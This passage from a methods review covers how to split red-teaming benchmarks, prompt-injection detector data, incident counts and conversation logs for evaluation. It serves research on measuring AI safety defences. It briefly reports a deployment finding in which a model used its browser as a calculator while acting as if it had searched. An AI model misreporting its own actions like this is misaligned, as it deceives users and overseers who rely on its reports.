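TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity after the model reads outside text. It did better on the later attacks, while the text classifier did much worse, so a later campaign isn't necessarily harder for every defence. The organisers changed several things at once, so the results don't show which change made attacks less successful in the second phase.

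Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting by team and phase to keep near-duplicates out of the test part. Another 110 teams joined in the second phase, so an evaluator could train on the first phase and test only on those teams.

Random splits can greatly overstate performance when attacks come from several collections. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to separate malicious from benign prompts in 18 datasets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. With one language model, AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

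The classifiers could succeed partly by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, and a separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Some of the fall in AUC could come from pooling scores that may be on different scales, since the classifiers were trained separately. But accuracy also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets that had their own test sets.

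Holding out attack types doesn't solve this problem if the training and test prompts still come from the same datasets. Fomin notes that an earlier evaluation of TaskTracker had this limitation.

### Attacks chosen because they worked

Competition organisers often turn successful attacks into a benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, for which the researchers selected up to five high-quality attacks per combination of model and target behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one of 2,679 attacks, which the researchers drew from successful attacks after removing duplicates.

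The competing models' scores are subject to the winner's curse because some attacks entered the benchmark after succeeding by luck. Rerunning the attacks would remove that luck, but people would still have designed them for those models. A model outside the competition did not affect which attacks were selected, so its score is a fairer test of whether they transfer. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on models that had not competed, the success rate was 58% for GPT-4o and 22.8% for GPT-5, though an attacker who could adapt to GPT-5 might do better.

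The number of attempts also has to match. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, explains that an attack with success probability p succeeds at least once in K independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If the training part records the best of many attempts and the test part records a single attempt, the attack will seem to have stopped working even if nothing has changed.

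Judging errors remain in both parts of any split. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 5.9%, which is almost six times the true rate.

### Weekly incident counts

Deployment logs often provide counts of incidents. Poisson thinning splits such a count by assigning each incident to the training or test part with an independent coin toss, but *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) notes that the parts are independent only if the count follows a Poisson distribution.

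Suppose a system has an average of 40 incidents a week, with a variance of 120. A Poisson count with that mean would have a variance of 40. The analyst assigns each incident to the training part X₁ or the test part X₂ with a fair coin. Given a total of X incidents, X₁ has mean X/2 and variance X/4. Its overall variance is the variance of X/2 plus the average of X/4:

Var(X₁) = 120/4 + 40/4 = 40.

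X₂ has the same variance. Because the parts add up to X,

120 = 40 + 40 + 2 Cov(X₁, X₂).

The covariance is therefore 20, and the correlation is 20/40 = 0.5. When the training count is above its mean, the test count will be above its own mean by half as much, on average.

*Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023) explains that the coin tosses add too little noise. For an even split, the correlation between the two parts is (variance − mean)/(variance + mean). When the variance is far above the mean, this correlation approaches 1, and splitting the data is little better than using the same data twice.

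The negative binomial method allows for the extra variation by assuming a variance of m + m²/r, where m is the mean and r is the overdispersion parameter. Here the mean is 40 and the variance is 120, so r is 20. For an even split, the analyst draws each week's probability from a Beta(10, 10) distribution instead of fixing it at 0.5.

For a week with 40 incidents, this raises the standard deviation of the training count from 3.2 to 5.3. Over repeated weeks, each part has a mean of 20 and a variance of 60. The two variances add to 120, which is the variance of the weekly total, so the covariance between the parts is zero. If the weekly totals are negative binomial, the parts are also independent.

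The repair requires the right family and the right r. If the true r is 20, assuming 40 would leave a correlation of 0.19, and assuming 10 would leave −0.23, by the formula in Neufeld and colleagues' 2023 paper. Analysts usually estimate r. In an example in their 2026 review, Neufeld and colleagues estimate one value for each gene from the same cells whose counts they thin. With a year of weekly counts, the estimated variance would have a standard error of about 20%, and an error of that size would leave a correlation of roughly ±0.1.

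A lasting change can also look like overdispersion. If a new feature raises the average from 20 incidents a week to 60, the variance across the year will include that increase. An analyst who uses this variance to thin the counts will add too much noise, so both before and after the change, weeks with high training counts will tend to have low test counts. Hivert and colleagues found that this kind of dependence produced false positives when they thinned counts from several clusters as if they all came from one distribution. Thinning each week separately also preserves any correlation between weeks, so the training part of one week may predict the test part of the next.

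Suppose each week has its own incident rate, and the count is Poisson given that rate. Poisson thinning is then correct for questions about the rate in one particular week, because both parts should reflect that rate. Negative binomial thinning is correct for questions about the average over many weeks, because an unusually bad week is then part of the chance error.

### Event times and bursts

An analyst who knows when each incident happened can thin the times by tossing a coin to assign each one to one of two sets. *Statistical learning and cross-validation for point processes* (2021) bases a form of cross-validation on thinning. The analyst fits a model of the event rate to one set and tests it on the other.

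The two sets are independent if the incidents form a Poisson process. This means that the number of incidents in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and that incidents in separate periods are independent. The rate can still vary in a fixed pattern, such as rising during working hours. *Detection of spatial pattern through independence of thinned processes* proves that the two sets are independent only if the original process is Poisson.

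Bursts violate this condition. Suppose the weekly number of outages follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, and each outage causes ten incidents within an hour. The weekly incident count again averages 40, but its variance is 4 × 10², or 400. If a fair coin toss assigns each incident to one of the two parts, their weekly counts have a correlation of (400 − 40)/(400 + 40), or 0.82.

The incident times in the training part contain even more information about the test part than the counts do. For any training incident, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other nine incidents from the same outage is in the test part. A model that only memorised the training times would therefore seem to predict the test incidents well, but it could not predict the next outage.

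If the log identifies the outages, the analyst can toss one coin for each outage and put all its incidents in the same part. The outages form a Poisson process in this example, so the two parts are independent. If the log doesn't identify the outages, the analyst can split by time and leave a gap longer than a typical burst.

*Comparison of Point Process Learning and its special case Takacs-Fiksel estimation* (2024) notes that a thinned point process does not generally belong to the same family of models as the original. A model that fits the event times in the training part well may therefore be the wrong type for the full log.

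### Incidents that nobody detects

A log contains only the incidents that a user reported or a monitor caught. Oketch, Fewster and Goodman (2026), in *A general framework for computation and estimation using the saddlepoint approximation*, describe such partial observation as thinning too. If X incidents happen and each is detected independently with probability p, the number recorded is binomial with X trials and success probability p. The analyst has only one of the two parts, the recorded incidents, and usually doesn't know p.

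An evaluator cannot estimate the incident rate from the recorded count without knowing the detection rate. An average of 40 recorded incidents could mean 80 incidents with 50% detected, or 400 with 10% detected. Thinning the recorded count again gives two parts that are consistent with each other but contain no evidence about the incidents the monitor missed. If there are 80 incidents on average and a better monitor raises detection from 50% to 75%, the average recorded count rises from 40 to 60 even though the system behaves no worse.

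Undetected incidents may also differ from detected ones. A filter trained and tested on recorded incidents could miss the same cases as the monitor and still score well. To estimate the detection rate, the developer has to check a random sample of the records the monitor did not flag.

### Repeated users and drift

Conversation logs contain many entries from the same people. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public logs to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that a user sends another message. Kireyev compared similar prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In the largest set of conversations, from the WildChat log, 92.9% came from internet addresses that appeared more than once.

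For GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. Grouping the 29,936 conversations by address made the standard error 6.55 times as large, so the conversations were about as informative as 700 independent ones. The 95% interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2 points, whereas without grouping it would have run from about 6 to 10 and suggested a clear effect. When Kireyev matched refused prompts only with prompts from other addresses, the estimate fell to 1.9 points. Much of the apparent effect came from persistent users who submitted the same prompt again.

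The prompts also changed over time. One fixed version of GPT-4 refused 8.4% of the prompts sampled from November 2023 and 25.4% of those from March 2024. A random split of the whole period would put the same mixture of months in both parts, and the average refusal rate would not match the rate in either the first month or the last.

The second log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has no user identifiers or dates, which rules out splitting it by user or by time. Kireyev grouped near-duplicate prompts instead. This accounts for repeated prompts but not for one person asking about many different things.

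### How researchers split conversation logs

Some researchers split these logs at random. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) randomly divided 10,000 WildChat conversations into one set for finding types of request that language models handle badly and another for testing those weaknesses. The same user or template could have been in both sets. The paper also tested the weaknesses on conversations from two other sources, ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena, which was a stronger test than the random split, and the results generally held up.

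Projects that train models to imitate users have split WildChat by user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) puts 90% of each country's users in the training part and 5% each in the tuning and test parts. Every large country contributes to all three parts, so the split tests the model on new users but not on new countries.

Different users can still send the same text. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that one prompt template appeared in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. The researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 384,336 conversations, and then split the data by user. The seven-word sequences in the first prompts of the training and test parts overlapped by 4.19%. Removing templates suits a study of natural conversation, but a developer whose future users will send the same templates should keep them.

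IP addresses identify users imperfectly, since several people can share one and a person's address can change. WildChat's later data contain huge spikes in the daily numbers of conversations and addresses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) avoids most of these spikes by using only conversations from before September 2024.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often that reply was harmful or deceptive. They used these rates to predict the new model's behaviour after release, then tested the predictions on the later deployment. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments.

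For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. The predictions beat a simple forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, which was no clear improvement overall. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions beat that forecast in eight. The largest error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

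Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. A random split of old conversations would not have revealed these errors, because both parts would have gone through the same simulation.

For the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more over the course of a deployment than between one deployment and the next, though updates to the system's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent conversations may predict misbehaviour better than a longer history. Predictions based on WildChat, which they date to 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

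### Splitting online experiments

Thinning works much better on online experiments than on conversation text. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with a control group. The estimated effect is an average over many users, so it is approximately normal and the company can calculate its variance.

Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2025), in *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting*, use such data to evaluate rules for estimating effects or deciding which features to launch. They randomly divide the users in each experiment, apply the rule to one part, and use the other part's estimate as an unbiased stand-in for the true effect. They then average the results over many experiments.

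The Amazon researchers also show how to avoid splitting the users when a rule requires only the estimated effect and its variance. They draw the two estimates from a normal distribution around the original one, which is normal thinning on a different scale. Rules that change how the estimate is calculated, for example by removing outliers, still require the individual data.

Both versions evaluate the rule on a smaller experiment than the company will use. Suppose the true effects and the estimation errors in the full experiments both have a variance of 1. Shrinking the estimates towards zero by the best amount reduces the squared error by 50% in the full experiments, but by about 67% when the estimates come from half the users. Noisier estimates benefit more from shrinkage, so an even split overstates its value.

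Giving the rule more users reduces this bias but makes the test noisier. In simulations with 5,000 experiments, it was best to give the rule more than half of the users. Repeating the split more than 30 times helped little, while adding experiments continued to help. Both parts of each experiment cover the same dates, so the split cannot show whether an effect will last.

The table lists usable splits for each kind of data.

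| Data | Main dependence | Usable split | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs during an adaptive red-team search | Each new prompt depends on earlier results | Hide some runs of every prompt until the search ends | How often the same prompts succeed |
| Finished collection of attacks | Testers reuse their own prompts | By tester | New testers in the same campaign |
| Finished collection of attacks | Attacks share a technique | By attack family | A kind of attack absent from training |
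| Attacks from several campaigns | Common sources within a campaign, and adaptation between campaigns | Train on earlier campaigns and test on a later one | Later attackers facing the defences of their time |
| Overdispersed weekly counts | Incidents in a week share a varying rate | Negative binomial thinning, if r is known and weeks are independent | Choices based on counts, for weeks with the same average |
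| Event times with bursts | Incidents share a cause | By whole burst, or by time with a gap | New bursts, or a later period |
| Conversations with user identifiers | Users return and copy templates | By user, with near-duplicates together | New users in the same period |
| Conversations with dates | Requests and systems change | By time | A later period, including returning users |
| Conversations without identifiers or dates | Unknown users and periods | By group of near-duplicate prompts | New prompts, possibly from the same users |
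| Online experiments | Both parts share the experiment's dates and conditions | By user within each experiment, or normal thinning of the estimates | An analysis rule on smaller experiments |
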